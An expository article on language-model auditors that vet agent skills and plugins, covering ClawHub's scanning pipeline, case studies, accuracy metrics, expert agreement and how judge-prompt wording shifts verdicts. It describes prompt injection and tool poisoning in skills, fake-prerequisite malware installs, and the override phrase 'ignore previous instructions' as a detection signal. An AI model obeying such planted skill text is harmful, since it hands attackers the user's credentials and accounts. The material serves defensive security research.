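# Language models as auditors of agent skills, tools and plugins: prompts, agreement and consistency

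## Agent extensions and the programs that vet them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model acts for a user. It runs commands, edits files, sends messages and calls online services, choosing each step based on what it has found so far. Many agents accept agent extensions, which are third-party additions that give an agent new abilities. An extension may be a skill, a tool server or a plugin (a package of code that adds features to the agent program itself). Some extensions are malicious, so the registries that distribute them run auditors, programs that inspect an extension and return a verdict on it. Many of these auditors are now built around a language model.

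### Skills, tool servers and the authority they gain

A skill is a folder whose main file, SKILL.md, holds instructions in ordinary prose. The folder may also contain scripts, reference documents or a list of requested permissions. When a skill's description looks useful for the task, the agent loads the full text into its context window (the text the model works from) and follows it. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) treats an installed skill as part of the agent's effective program, although most of that program is natural language.

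An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting agents to outside software. Each tool has a natural-language description that the agent reads to decide when and how to call it. A malicious author can hide instructions in the description, an attack that security researchers call tool poisoning, or change the description after users have come to trust the server. A skill supplies a procedure and often depends on MCP servers for access to mail, files or accounts.

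A skill has no permissions of its own and uses the agent's. Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, notes that nothing isolates a skill's logic from the agent's authority. It says that installing a skill hands over complete control of the agent's identity, so a malicious skill can act through the user's logged-in sessions without a conventional software exploit. How much that exposes depends on the agent. OpenClaw, which users host on their own machines, can run shell commands, change files and make network requests, so a skill can reach nearly the whole computer unless the user sandboxes the agent. MCP servers raise a similar worry. Koc and colleagues cite safety audits in which servers on the user's machine enabled major exploits with the privileges of the program that called them.

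### Harm that antivirus engines do not read

A skill can do damage without containing a malicious file for an antivirus engine to find. VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that runs submitted files past dozens of antivirus engines, gives an example in *From Automation to Infection* (2026). None of the engines flagged a skill named "Yahoo Finance", whose archive held almost no code. But its SKILL.md told users that they had to install a prerequisite first. On Windows, this meant downloading a password-protected archive from a stranger's GitHub account and running the program inside. On a Mac, it meant running a script, disguised in Base64 encoding, that fetched a second file from a remote server.

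Only the programs at the end of these two routes were the kind of malware that antivirus engines detect. Engines from several vendors flagged the Windows program once VirusTotal submitted it separately. Sixteen engines flagged the Mac program, and further analysis identified it as a variant of Atomic Stealer, which collects passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. The skill itself was only a paragraph of setup instructions that led to these programs. A language model did flag that paragraph, because the demand to download and run unknown code is clear from the meaning of the text.

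The instructions can also address the agent instead of the user. In *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at the security vendor Snyk confirmed 76 malicious payloads after scanning skills from ClawHub (OpenClaw's public registry) and a second marketplace. Their detectors found malicious code patterns in all 76 and prompt injection, which is text planted to make a model follow an attacker's wishes, in 91%. They add that injection alone can produce malware-like behaviour, without any malicious code for a scanner to find.

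They also describe a skill for Moltbook, a social network for agents, that downloads a fresh copy of its instructions on every run. Even a careful audit of the published version therefore can't show what later versions will contain.

### ClawHavoc and the start of registry scanning

Koi Security published its report on the ClawHavoc campaign on 1 February 2026. The firm had audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which used fake prerequisites to install Atomic Stealer (The Hacker News, 2026). An OpenClaw bot, which is a language-model agent, helped with this early audit. Koi later raised its count of malicious skills to 824 as the marketplace grew. VirusTotal traced 314 malicious skills to a single ClawHub account.

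OpenClaw responded by partnering with VirusTotal, as The Hacker News reported in *OpenClaw Integrates VirusTotal Scanning to Detect Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026). At first, OpenClaw packed each new skill into an archive, computed its hash (a fingerprint of the exact contents) and looked that up in VirusTotal's database. If the database had no analysis of the archive, it went to Code Insight, VirusTotal's language-model service. A benign verdict from Code Insight meant automatic approval, a suspicious one meant a warning label, and a malicious one blocked the download, so a single model's verdict in effect decided whether users could download the skill. Every active skill was rechecked daily. The founders warned that the scanning was no "silver bullet", since a skill that does harm through natural language triggers no virus signature and a carefully built injection might slip past.

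### Kinds of auditor

The oldest and simplest auditors use pattern rules to search text and code for fixed signs of danger, such as a call that runs shell commands, a password written into a file or the phrase "ignore previous instructions". Rules are fast and always produce the same result for the same file, but they cannot determine whether a backup tool has a good reason to read the user's files.

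Antivirus reputation services compare files, web addresses and domains with what security vendors already know. VirusTotal is one such service and collects verdicts from roughly seventy engines. The name "VirusTotal" can refer to two quite different auditors, these engines and Code Insight. In the ClawHub dataset discussed below, it refers to the engines and reputation services.

A single LLM judge is a language model that receives all or part of an extension and returns a verdict in one call. Code Insight, which is close to this type, uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash to read a skill's SKILL.md file and then any scripts the file refers to. It reports what the skill does from a security standpoint: whether it fetches outside code, touches sensitive data or tries to coerce the agent.

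Snyk's Agent Scan and NVIDIA's SkillSpector are hybrids that combine rules with model calls. Agent Scan, the engine behind the 76 confirmed cases, has one specialised scanner per category of threat, and these are built from customised LLM judges and deterministic rules.

An agentic auditor chooses its own steps before it reaches a verdict. It may open one file, follow a reference to another, call a tool or send the extension a test input. OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), for example, puts scanner reports and a copy of the skill in a temporary workspace, where Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inspects the files, does its own research and writes the verdict. Such an auditor costs more to run than a single model call, and its verdict depends on what it chose to inspect.

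### One skill's passage through ClawHub

Koc and colleagues describe the registry's pipeline as it stood on 31 May 2026, when they took a snapshot of 67,453 public skills. They work at the OpenClaw Foundation, which runs the registry, and NVIDIA, which builds one of its scanners. One of their cases is a controller for Roku television devices, published by a known OpenClaw maintainer.

A publisher submits a skill by linking a source repository or uploading a bundle. Before the skill reaches the catalogue, it must pass scanning and evaluation and receive a skill card, a short document about the skill. The design also includes a cryptographic signature, but this stage is still a proposal.

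At the scanning stage, static rules search the bundle for dangerous calls, exposed secrets and untrusted install sources. VirusTotal's engines check the bundled files against known malware. SkillSpector checks the instructions and declared capabilities for "agentic risk", such as more authority than the task needs or a description that conceals part of the skill's behaviour. None of these scanners fully observes what an agent does when it runs the skill, and they seldom flag the same skills.

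Their reports then go to ClawScan, along with the skill's provenance, its metadata and the registry's moderation history. A language model uses all of this to give one verdict: clean, suspicious or malicious. In the snapshot, that model was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 99.6% of skills. ClawScan rated the Roku controller suspicious. The skill did what it promised, but it could also be controlled through Telegram and a local channel on the machine, with poor disclosure and no clear limit on who could issue commands. Koc and colleagues consider the skill genuine and see no malice in it.

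ClawScan does not base its verdict on how many scanners flag a skill. Of the 206 skills it judged malicious, 50 had no positive result from any scanner, and 13,633 skills it judged clean had a SkillSpector warning. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, the registry's guide for users, the main test is coherence, meaning whether a skill's name, summary, requested authority and contents fit together as a user would expect. A skill with a powerful capability can pass if the author discloses the capability and the skill's purpose requires it.

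ClawHub's *Claw Secure Auditor* (2026) page shows this reasoning in a verdict from March, when the smaller GPT-5-mini did the review. The skill was presented as a security checker with VirusTotal integration and requested an API key. The model found that the code did only local pattern checks and exempted itself from them. It rated the skill "suspicious" with high confidence, summarized the mismatch and advised asking the author for an explanation.

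Across the snapshot, ClawScan rated 61.9% of skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious. "Suspicious" means that a person should review the skill before trusting it, and OpenClaw defines it for users in much the same way. The audit page shows the result as a status of Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious, with a separate risk level for how much power the skill has.

Since May, OpenClaw has added A.I.G, a scanner from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, to the pipeline, and it no longer lists VirusTotal as part of the audit in the latest version of the guide. Figures from the snapshot therefore describe the pipeline only as it was configured when the snapshot was taken.

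### How SkillSpector arrives at a score

SkillSpector looks for 64 patterns in 16 categories. NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* documentation describes a static first pass. It parses code to find calls that execute other code, traces data from sources such as environment variables (where users often keep passwords and API keys) to network requests, matches known malware signatures and looks up each dependency in a public vulnerability database. Some patterns exist only because a skill is a prompt. Help Net Security's *SkillSpector* article highlights invisible characters that hide instructions from human readers, and triggers that shadow a built-in command so that an ordinary request activates the skill.

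The second pass is optional and needs access to a language model. The model reads the findings in context, discards those it considers false alarms and explains the rest. It can also check, as NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* describes, whether a skill's claims match what its code appears to do, which pattern matching does badly. Because a skill is itself a set of instructions to a model, the prompt includes protections against skills that try to influence the model's verdict.

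Each finding then adds points according to its severity. With C critical, H high, M medium and L low findings, the published rule is:

score = k × (50C + 25H + 10M + 5L)

Here k is 1.3 if the skill contains executable scripts and 1 otherwise. The score has a maximum of 100. A score up to 20 means safe, 21 to 50 means caution, and anything higher means "do not install".

Trail of Bits, a security firm, wrote a deliberately malicious skill that is described as a CSV summariser but also prints every environment variable. In the sample output that OpenClaw publishes with ClawScan, SkillSpector reports one high finding, for harvesting those variables, and one medium finding, for a missing permission declaration. The published scoring rule gives 1.3 × 35, or 45.5, but the sample shows a score of 31. NVIDIA's own sample report, with two high findings and a Python script, shows 78 where the rule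 gives 65. Both scores fall in the band that the rule predicts, but the published arithmetic cannot be the whole calculation, at least for the versions that produced these samples.

The score's bands are harder to defend than its arithmetic. A skill built to be malicious gets "caution", and Cisco's scanner, in the same sample, rates it safe with no findings. Koc and colleagues report a score of 100 for a skill that openly copies a user's meeting notes to local files, which ClawScan rated clean and which they consider legitimate. The score adds up risky capabilities but doesn't measure whether the author means harm, so a registry that blocked everything above 50 would remove useful skills and leave the malicious one available.

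### Recall, precision and false-positive rate

Measuring how often an auditor is right requires knowing which skills are malicious. Suppose human reviewers have determined which of 100 hypothetical skills are malicious, and an auditor then either passes each skill or flags it as suspicious or malicious.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Benign | 9 | 81 | 90 |
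| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Recall, the share of malicious skills that the auditor flags, is 80% (8 of 10). Precision, the share of flags that are right, is about 47% (8 of 17). The false-positive rate, the share of benign skills that the auditor flags, is 10% (9 of 90). Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 89% here, but it is a poor guide because an auditor that passed every skill would score 90%.

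Precision also depends on how rare malicious skills are. Suppose the same auditor, with the same recall and false-positive rate, checked a registry of 10,000 skills of which 30 were malicious, roughly the proportion that received ClawHub's malicious verdict. It would catch 24 of the 30 and wrongly flag 997 others, so only about one flag in 43 would be correct. NVIDIA states that the model pass raises SkillSpector's precision to about 87%. That figure alone does not show how many malicious skills get through, and it may not hold for a different mix of skills.

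An auditor's decision threshold is the amount of evidence it requires before it flags a skill. Lowering the threshold catches more malicious skills but also flags more harmless ones.

These calculations need the reviewers' labels as a reference standard. ClawHub's verdicts cannot replace them because they are silver labels, which an automated process produced and no person has checked. Scoring an auditor against those verdicts would measure its agreement with GPT-5.5. Comparing two auditors with each other, or one auditor's verdict with its own earlier one, requires no reference standard, so neither comparison can show that a verdict is correct.

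## What the auditor is asked to decide

An auditor, like the reviewers who label skills for a reference standard, needs a rule for what to flag. A flag can mean at least four things: that the author intends harm, that the extension has a weakness an attacker could exploit, that it has more authority than its task needs, or that it does something its author did not disclose. A registry should remove a malicious skill, but an honest author can fix the other three problems by patching the vulnerability, dropping the unneeded permission or correcting the description.

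### Four things a flag can mean

To judge whether a skill is malicious, an auditor has to infer its author's intent from text and code. Malicious authors usually hide their intent, as in the "Yahoo Finance" skill whose fake prerequisite installed malware, but not always. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), which scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces, argues that even a skill that openly declares itself malicious should be flagged. A harmless-looking skill could tell the agent to download the malicious one, and the user would never see the declaration.

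A skill can have an exploitable vulnerability even if its developer meant no harm. The audit on ClawHub's *Stealth Browser* page found that a crafted web address could make the skill run shell commands on the user's machine. The skill is open about being designed to get past websites' bot defences, and the audit treats the command problem as a bug to fix.

Whether authority is excessive depends on the task. In the review on ClawHub's *Deepsafe Scan* (2026) page, GPT-5-mini found that the skill was a coherent security scanner but that it also picks up language-model credentials stored on the machine and edits the agent's configuration file. It rated the skill suspicious with high confidence because users would not expect a scanner to do either.

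Undisclosed behaviour is a mismatch between an extension's description and what the extension does. It may be deliberate, or the author may have forgotten to list an environment variable. ClawHub's *Moderation and Account Safety* guide lists misleading metadata and undeclared credentials as grounds for reporting a skill, separately from malicious listings.

OpenClaw shows a skill's risk level separately from its audit status because a skill can have a lot of authority without having too much. For example, a skill that publishes posts from the user's account needs access to that account, so it might get a medium risk level and a "Review" status without anyone suspecting its author.

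SkillSpector's most common finding in the ClawHub snapshot is a failure to keep to least privilege, meaning that a skill has more authority than it needs. Koc and colleagues report this finding for 9,641 skills, of which ClawScan rated 4,593 clean. They also point out that data-exfiltration findings appear in slightly more clean skills (1,196) than suspicious ones (996), since sending data somewhere is legitimate when the user has asked for it. The snapshot has many more clean skills, however, so the rate is lower among them, at 2.9% compared with 3.9% for suspicious skills. That difference is still small next to the one for dangerous code execution, which appears in 0.7% of clean skills and 5.2% of suspicious ones.

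### Four skills from ClawHub

ClawScan rated the note-syncing skill, scald/granola, clean despite a SkillSpector score of 100. The skill reads the notes through the login session of the user's desktop app. This access is sensitive because anyone who stole the session could read the notes, but the skill cannot work without it, and its description is open about what the skill does. Koc and colleagues pair it with a health-data skill, also rated clean with a score of 100, that handles biometric records and account tokens. They interpret such a score as describing what the user accepts by installing the skill. On that reading, neither skill has any of the four properties, and both the score and the verdict are right.

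The Roku controller has several of them but is not malicious. An earlier listing on ClawHub's *roku* page shows the problems the reviewing model found. The skill's metadata installs a Node program, but the bundled files are Python scripts. The script that handles Telegram commands needs an access token that is missing from the metadata. A later audit of the same skill lists ten SkillSpector findings, the most serious being the mismatch between description and behaviour. It also describes weaknesses that an outsider could exploit. Other programs on the machine may be able to write commands to the skill's control channel, and the setup examples use "secret" as the password. All 61 antivirus vendors in that audit called the skill clean, which is also correct, since it contains no known malware.

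Another Roku remote skill, listed on ClawHub's *Roku Control* (2026) page, passed its audit in May. It also lets an agent operate a television, but the audit found only local control that matched the description. The two skills differ in both code and documentation, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of disclosure. The comparison does show that the first skill was not flagged for its ability to operate the device.

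The browser skill, pkiv/browse, reverses the pattern, since its description fully discloses what it does and the verdict is "malicious". It promotes ways to get past CAPTCHAs (puzzles that tell people from programs), Cloudflare (a service that many websites use to block bots) and bot detection generally, including disguised browsers and proxies that route traffic through home internet connections. The person who installs it gets what the description promises, and any harm falls on the websites. Koc and colleagues describe the verdict as a refusal to distribute abuse tooling. The verdict fits the registry's content rules, since OpenClaw's *Acceptable usage* policy lists CAPTCHA bypass and anti-bot evasion as "not okay". Another copy of the policy forbids "automation built to avoid detection" but accepts some topics in a narrow defensive or consent-based setting.

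Other stealth browsers fared better. ClawHub's *Browser Automation Stealth* page shows "Suspicious" from VirusTotal and "Benign" from OpenClaw's own scan, which found that the skill's name, documentation and metadata consistently described a stealth tool. The skill on ClawHub's *stealthy-auto-browse* (2026) page passed a VirusTotal audit, which noted that it could get past Cloudflare and extract cookies and that these features matched its stated purpose. An auditor asked whether a skill does what it claims would pass all of these tools, but one asked whether the registry should carry it should reject them all unless the consent exception applies. The difference between the two questions explains the mixed results, but a content rule still fails if it blocks one stealth browser and passes another.

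The last case, oliveskin/agent-tinman, has an antivirus detection and contains the phrase "ignore previous instructions", but it stays "suspicious" pending human review. The phrase proves little by itself. In one security skill, ClawHub's reviewing model labelled it expected because the skill lists injection phrases in order to detect them. In another, ClawHub's review labelled it unexpected and possibly an attempt to manipulate a model, because a scanner's documentation did not need it. For one plugin with similar signs, OpenClaw (2026) required human review even though the model's response was benign. That is a sensible precaution, since planted text could have influenced the model. In cases like these, "suspicious" means the registry has not yet decided, which is distinct from the four properties.

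### The potentially unwanted application

Koc and colleagues see the browser skill as closer to a potentially unwanted application (PUA) than to a credential stealer. In endpoint security, the protection of individual computers, a PUA is a program that security vendors do not class as malware but that users or administrators may have good reason to keep out. Koc and colleagues cite Microsoft, which separates PUAs from malware but still classifies some kinds, such as evasion software, as relevant to policy.

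ClawHub has no such label, so it gives the browser skill the same "malicious" verdict as skills that steal passwords. This makes both moderation and measurement harder. An antivirus engine that finds nothing in the browser skill is working correctly, but anyone who scores it against the registry's verdict will count that result as a miss.

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* has a separate category for tools that are offensive by design but do not attack the agent or its user. Human reviewers examined 359 flags and judged 131 malicious, 80 offensive or dual-use and 27 false alarms. The remaining 121 were still in dispute after independent review, and the study excludes them from its precision figures. Precision on the 238 settled flags is 55% if only the malicious skills count as correct and 89% if the offensive or dual-use ones count too.

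### Why disagreement need not be error

These cases support an argument about scanners that flag different skills:

1. The scanners answer different questions.
2. Their answers can all be true of the same extension.
3. So low agreement alone does not show that any scanner is wrong.

There is good evidence that the questions differ for ClawHub's own scanners, and the results follow the division between known malware, code patterns and agentic risk. SkillSpector warns about 75.3% of the skills that ClawScan rates suspicious but only 6.8% of those it rates malicious, while VirusTotal flags 12.7% of the suspicious skills and 72.8% of the malicious ones. ClawScan reads the scanners' reports before giving its verdict, so part of this pattern may reflect how it uses them.

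The answers can all be true at once. The Roku controller, for example, contains no known malware, has an undisclosed Telegram channel, and has an author who means no harm.

Koc and colleagues go further than the argument allows when they write that "disagreement is the finding, not a defect", and that the small overlap does not reflect deficiencies in the scanners. Because the scanners address different questions, their answers can all be true, but any or all of them could still be wrong. Without human labels for each question, low agreement doesn't show whether a scanner answers its own question well or badly.

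### Scanners that claim the same target

The argument gets weaker when tools claim to detect the same thing. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners for malicious skills on 80 malicious and 60 benign examples. Cisco's scanner flagged 33 of the benign skills in its default configuration and 40 with its optional language-model analyser switched on. The paper's own system flagged five. Cisco's default configuration therefore flagged at least 28 benign skills that the paper's system did not, and if the labels are right, it was wrong about each of them.

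Even here the questions may not have matched completely. Some scanner configurations produce a list of alerts but no yes-or-no verdict, so Truong-Le and colleagues counted a skill as flagged once its alerts reached a threshold they had chosen on separate examples. A scanner that warns about risky capabilities is then graded on whether it identifies malicious authors. That is fair if a registry wants to block malicious skills automatically, but it is a less fair test of whether each alert was true.

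*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compares five scanners on the same 27,111 skills from the Skills.sh marketplace. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills, but 6,032 of those were flagged by only one, and just 33 by all five. The comparison reduces each scanner's result to pass or fail, which makes the scanners appear to be judging the same thing. One of them, an analyser that Holzbauer and colleagues built on GPT-5.3, looks for network communication, credential handling, persistence and potential for abuse. A legitimate skill can have most of these, so a "fail" from this analyser is closer to a judgement of risk than of intent.

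The same study shows that agreement between scanners can also be misleading. Holzbauer and colleagues sampled skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own analyser had rated high risk, and had a language model compare each with the rest of its GitHub repository. Only 15 of the 2,887 combinations of skill and repository (0.52%) remained suspicious. As a check, two researchers independently inspected 18 repositories from the flagged set and judged all of them benign.

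The 0.52% is not an estimate of how many of the skills were malicious, because a skill stayed on the list only if it matched a repository that itself looked suspicious. A harmful skill planted in an innocent project could therefore drop out. But if most of the removed flags were false alarms about malice, two scanners had agreed on them and both been wrong, though they may still have been right that the skills were risky.

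So the argument holds for ClawHub's mixed set of scanners, but not for tools that assess only whether a skill is malicious. A shared label is weak evidence that tools assess only that. Low agreement gives a registry reason to find out what each tool measures and then check its results against human labels.

### How far human experts agree

Human experts also disagree about labels. *MedSkillAudit* (Hou, Lao and colleagues, 2026) measured this disagreement on 75 medical research skills while testing an automated auditor. Two expert reviewers gave each skill a quality score from 0 to 100 and placed it on a four-step scale: production ready, limited release, beta only or reject. They also noted whether the skill's failures posed a high risk to patients or to scientific integrity.

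The experts' scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.300 (95% confidence interval 0.080 to 0.490). This statistic is roughly the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the skills rather than from rater differences or noise, and identical scores would give 1. On the four-step scale, the weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.270. The two scores for a skill differed by 13.8 points on average and by 50.6 in one case. Disagreement over release required adjudication for 48 of the 75 skills (64%).

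The study rated skills on general fitness for release, not on malice. The lowest-scoring skill presented made-up data as real results from an online service, and another could not be installed because its dependencies conflicted. These are serious faults in a research tool, but they do not suggest that anyone meant harm. Experts might agree more about password theft than about the quality of a literature search, so its agreement figures cannot be used to estimate agreement on malicious skills.

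The study design probably lowered agreement as well. The reviewers had no calibration sessions, in which raters score practice examples and compare their reasoning. "Expert 1" was two people, one for the first 45 skills and a colleague for the other 30. Agreement also varied with the type of skill: only one of 15 skills for designing study protocols needed adjudication, while all 15 for academic writing did.

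The automated auditor's scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.449 with the average of the two experts' scores, higher than the experts' correlation with each other. Hou and colleagues find this encouraging, but averaging two scores cancels some of each rater's error, which makes the average easier to match than a single expert's scores. On the release scale, the auditor's weighted kappa with the consensus was 0.215, slightly below the experts' kappa with each other.

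For the academic-writing skills, the auditor's scores correlated negatively with the experts' scores (−0.567), even though both used the same rubric dimensions. The auditor deducted points for regular paragraph structure and standard scientific hedging, which it treated as signs of machine-written prose, while the experts considered these features good scientific writing. Hou and colleagues conclude that the auditor and the experts were largely measuring different things.

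Reviewers of possible malware can also disagree often, as they did on 121 of the 359 flags. A detector had already flagged all of those skills, so hard cases were probably common among them. The two researchers who checked repositories for Holzbauer and colleagues, however, agreed on all 18.

### Silver labels and reference standards

Silver labels don't require human review, so an automated process can label a whole registry. Researchers can use the labels to study patterns or to train a model that sorts skills for review. Koc and colleagues treat each scanner as a noisy source of unknown accuracy and suggest combining the scanners' results statistically to produce a better label. They warn that a different model or moderation policy could move the boundary between clean and suspicious, where most of the snapshot's skills lie. SkillSpector relies partly on a language model and ClawScan's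 verdict comes from one, so a match between them may also be circular, reflecting tendencies the models share.

A reference standard takes more work. Reviewers need written rules, and they should label each item independently before discussing it, without seeing the scanners' output. If the original labels are kept after disagreements are settled, readers can see how contested each final label was. Koc and colleagues say that people have independently verified some skills in their snapshot as malicious, but the first release leaves those labels out. For a later version, they propose that reviewers concentrate on disputed skills and record purpose, behaviour, privileges, data destinations, secret handling and hidden instructions separately. The registry could then derive a verdict from those records. The records would preserve distinctions that a single label loses, and the registry would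 not have to label everything again if it changed its policy on stealth browsers.

A reference standard is still valid only for the question its annotators were told to answer. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) told annotators to flag any definite concern that warranted human review, which covers more than malice, but not to flag a skill for sensitive capability alone. Under that rule, annotators would probably flag the Roku controller but not the note-syncing skill. An antivirus engine scored against the same labels would lose marks for every privacy concern it missed, although it was never designed to look for them.

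## How the wording of a judge prompt changes the verdict

The judge prompt tells an LLM judge what to look for, what to decide and how to answer, much as written rules do for human annotators. If a registry rewrites the prompt, the number of flags may rise or fall even though the model and the skills stay the same. If it rises, the judge may have become better at telling malicious skills from harmless ones, or the new prompt may only have lowered the decision threshold, so that the judge flags skills on less evidence.

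### The parts of a judge prompt

A judge prompt can have seven parts: a role, a definition of the offence, a checklist of threats, examples, a set of permitted labels, a requirement to quote evidence and a rule for doubtful cases. If a prompt leaves one out, the model has to rely on its training instead.

A judge prompt can give the model a role. *SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) casts it as a senior cybersecurity researcher who specialises in AI agents. Such a role may set the tone of a review, but it doesn't define what counts as a violation.

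The prompt in *SkillScreen* (2026) defines a skill as malicious if it steals credentials, conceals a payload, deceives the user, gains privileges it should not have, commits sabotage or tries to override what the user wants. Most of these offences imply that the user did not agree to what happened, so reading credentials is not enough to count as stealing them. The condensed prompt in *SkillVetBench* tells the model to evaluate the skill for security risk and report whether it is vulnerable. A skill with a careless shell command written by an honest author would count as vulnerable under that wording, but probably not as malicious under SkillScreen's.

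The *SkillVetBench* prompt includes a checklist of 15 threat categories, from command injection to memory poisoning, which means planting content in the notes an agent keeps between sessions. A long checklist may stop the model from overlooking a rare attack. But with this one the model must also flag install steps and over-broad access, which are common in useful skills, so it may produce more flags of every kind.

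A judge prompt can include example skills with their correct verdicts. A prompt with no examples is called zero-shot, and one with a few is called few-shot. The few-shot prompt in *SkillScreen* alternates four malicious skills with four benign ones, so neither label dominates. *SkillScreen* uses eight new examples for a second test set, because three of the original ones appear in that set and the prompt would have given the judge their labels.

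The permitted labels determine how a judge can classify a doubtful skill. SkillScreen's judge returns a yes-or-no answer and a probability between 0 and 1. ClawScan can also answer "suspicious", so its flag rate in the ClawHub snapshot is 38.1% if that middle label counts as a flag and 0.3% if it doesn't.

Some prompts also require the model to quote the text that supports its verdict. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) uses such a prompt to judge records of what agents did with malicious skills, and the prompt also forbids guesses about likely intent. Requiring quotes works only if a program checks that the quotes exist, because one weak judge invented quotes for most of the attacks it labeled successful.

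The last part tells the model how to handle doubtful cases. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection against agents, tells its judge not to count an attack as successful just because the planted instruction appears in an email or a tool's output. A skill auditor could use a similar rule for security tools that contain the phrase "ignore previous instructions" so they can detect it.

### Two prompts for one backup skill

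Nightly Backup is an invented skill that, according to its description, copies a project folder to the user's own cloud storage. Its instructions tell the agent to read the storage key from the user's credentials file, compress the folder and upload it to the address in the user's settings.

A broad prompt for judging this skill might read:

> You are a malware analyst. A skill is malicious if it reads credentials or sends local files to a remote server. Check for credential access, uploads and hidden instructions. Answer MALICIOUS or CLEAN. If you are unsure, answer MALICIOUS.

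A narrow prompt might read:

> You review skills for a public registry. A skill is malicious if it takes data or access that the user has not agreed to give. Check whether each credential and each upload serves the stated purpose and goes where the user chose. Answer MALICIOUS or CLEAN, and quote the lines that show the harm. If no line shows it, answer CLEAN.

A model that understands the skill correctly and follows the broad prompt answers "malicious", because the skill reads credentials and sends files away. Either is enough under that prompt's definition, so the rule about being unsure doesn't apply. A model that understands the skill just as well but follows the narrow prompt answers "clean", because the upload needs the key, the upload is the stated purpose and the user chose the destination.

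If one line changes so that the upload goes to a fixed address belonging to the skill's author, the broad prompt still produces "malicious", as it did for the honest version. The narrow prompt's verdict changes to "malicious", with the new address as the quoted evidence, so only the narrow prompt distinguishes the honest backup from the theft in this pair of skills.

The rule for doubtful cases, by contrast, changes how many skills the judge flags without making it better at telling malicious skills from honest ones. Suppose a skill takes its upload address from a file that the judge cannot see. Under the narrow prompt, the judge answers "clean" because no line shows harm. If that prompt instead ended with "If you are unsure, answer MALICIOUS", the verdict would change for every skill with a hidden address. The registry would then block more skills that steal data, but also more honest backup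 skills.

### Discrimination and the decision threshold

Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics and psychology, measures these two effects separately. It uses the hit rate, which is another name for recall, and the false-alarm rate, which is the false-positive rate:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%.

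The formulas assume that the judge in effect gives each skill an evidence score and flags those above a threshold. The scores of malicious skills form a bell curve, and those of benign skills form another of the same width, centred lower. d′ is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. It measures discrimination, and a judge with a d′ of 0 flags malicious and benign skills equally often. c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. A judge with a positive c needs strong evidence to flag a skill, while weak evidence is enough for one with a negative c. Moving the threshold changes c and the rates at which the judge flags malicious and benign skills, but not d′.

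Suppose two prompts, used with the same model on the same skills, give these invented results:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-threshold prompt | 74% | 5% | 2.29 | 0.50 |
| Low-threshold prompt | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |

For the high-threshold prompt, d′ is 0.643 − (−1.645), or 2.29. For the low-threshold prompt, it is 1.282 − (−0.842), or 2.12. The low-threshold prompt catches many more malicious skills, but it discriminates slightly worse. The wording mainly changes how readily the judge flags a skill. If the registry kept the high-threshold prompt and lowered its threshold until it also flagged 20% of benign skills, the model predicts a hit rate of about 93%.

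In a registry of 10,000 skills with 30 malicious ones, the high-threshold prompt would catch about 22 of them and wrongly flag about 500 other skills. The low-threshold prompt would catch 27 and wrongly flag about 2,000. Whether five more catches justify 1,500 more false alarms depends on who has to review them.

The d′ measure assumes that scores follow bell curves, and real scores may not. It is also unstable in small tests, and it has no finite value when the hit rate is 100% or the false-alarm rate is 0%. A study of judge prompts should still report both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, because the hit rate alone makes any prompt that flags more items look like an improvement.

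### SkillVetBench and its baselines

Results from SkillVetBench, a benchmark and public leaderboard for auditing skills, at first seem to show that prompting has a large effect. In *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) tested auditors on 78 skills they describe as confirmed malicious and 22 benign ones, all from ClawHub. The *SkillVetBench* paper, which presents the leaderboard, reports that a zero-shot model missed 26% of the malicious skills, a few-shot model missed 22%, and SkillVetBench's own judge missed none.

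The miss rates of 26% and 22% for the two baselines cover only command injection, so they are wrong as overall rates. The benchmark's detailed results show that the zero-shot model missed 7 of the 27 command-injection skills and the few-shot model missed 6. The benchmark gives no results for either model on its nine memory-poisoning skills. Across the other 69, the zero-shot model caught 46 and missed 33%, while the few-shot model caught 52 and missed 25%. Of the 22 benign skills, the zero-shot model wrongly flagged three and the few-shot model wrongly flagged two.

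These counts give a d′ of 1.53 for the zero-shot prompt and 2.02 for the few-shot prompt, with almost the same c (0.33 and 0.32). This suggests that the examples improved discrimination without moving the threshold, but the evidence is thin. The few-shot prompt caught one more skill in each of the six categories, and wrongly flagging one more benign skill would have removed about half of the gain in d′.

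SkillVetBench's own judge works from a much longer prompt. It scores each skill from 0 to 3 on five dimensions: how easily outside text can redirect the skill, how sensitive its data is, how hard its actions are to undo, how many people an exploit could harm, and how much more dangerous the skill becomes in combination with others. A formula turns these into a score from 0 to 10:

score = [2 × (redirection + reach + combination) + 1.5 × (sensitivity + irreversibility)] / 2.7

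A score below 4 means benign, 4 to 6.9 means suspicious, and 7 or more means malicious. The benchmark counts either "suspicious" or "malicious" as a detection.

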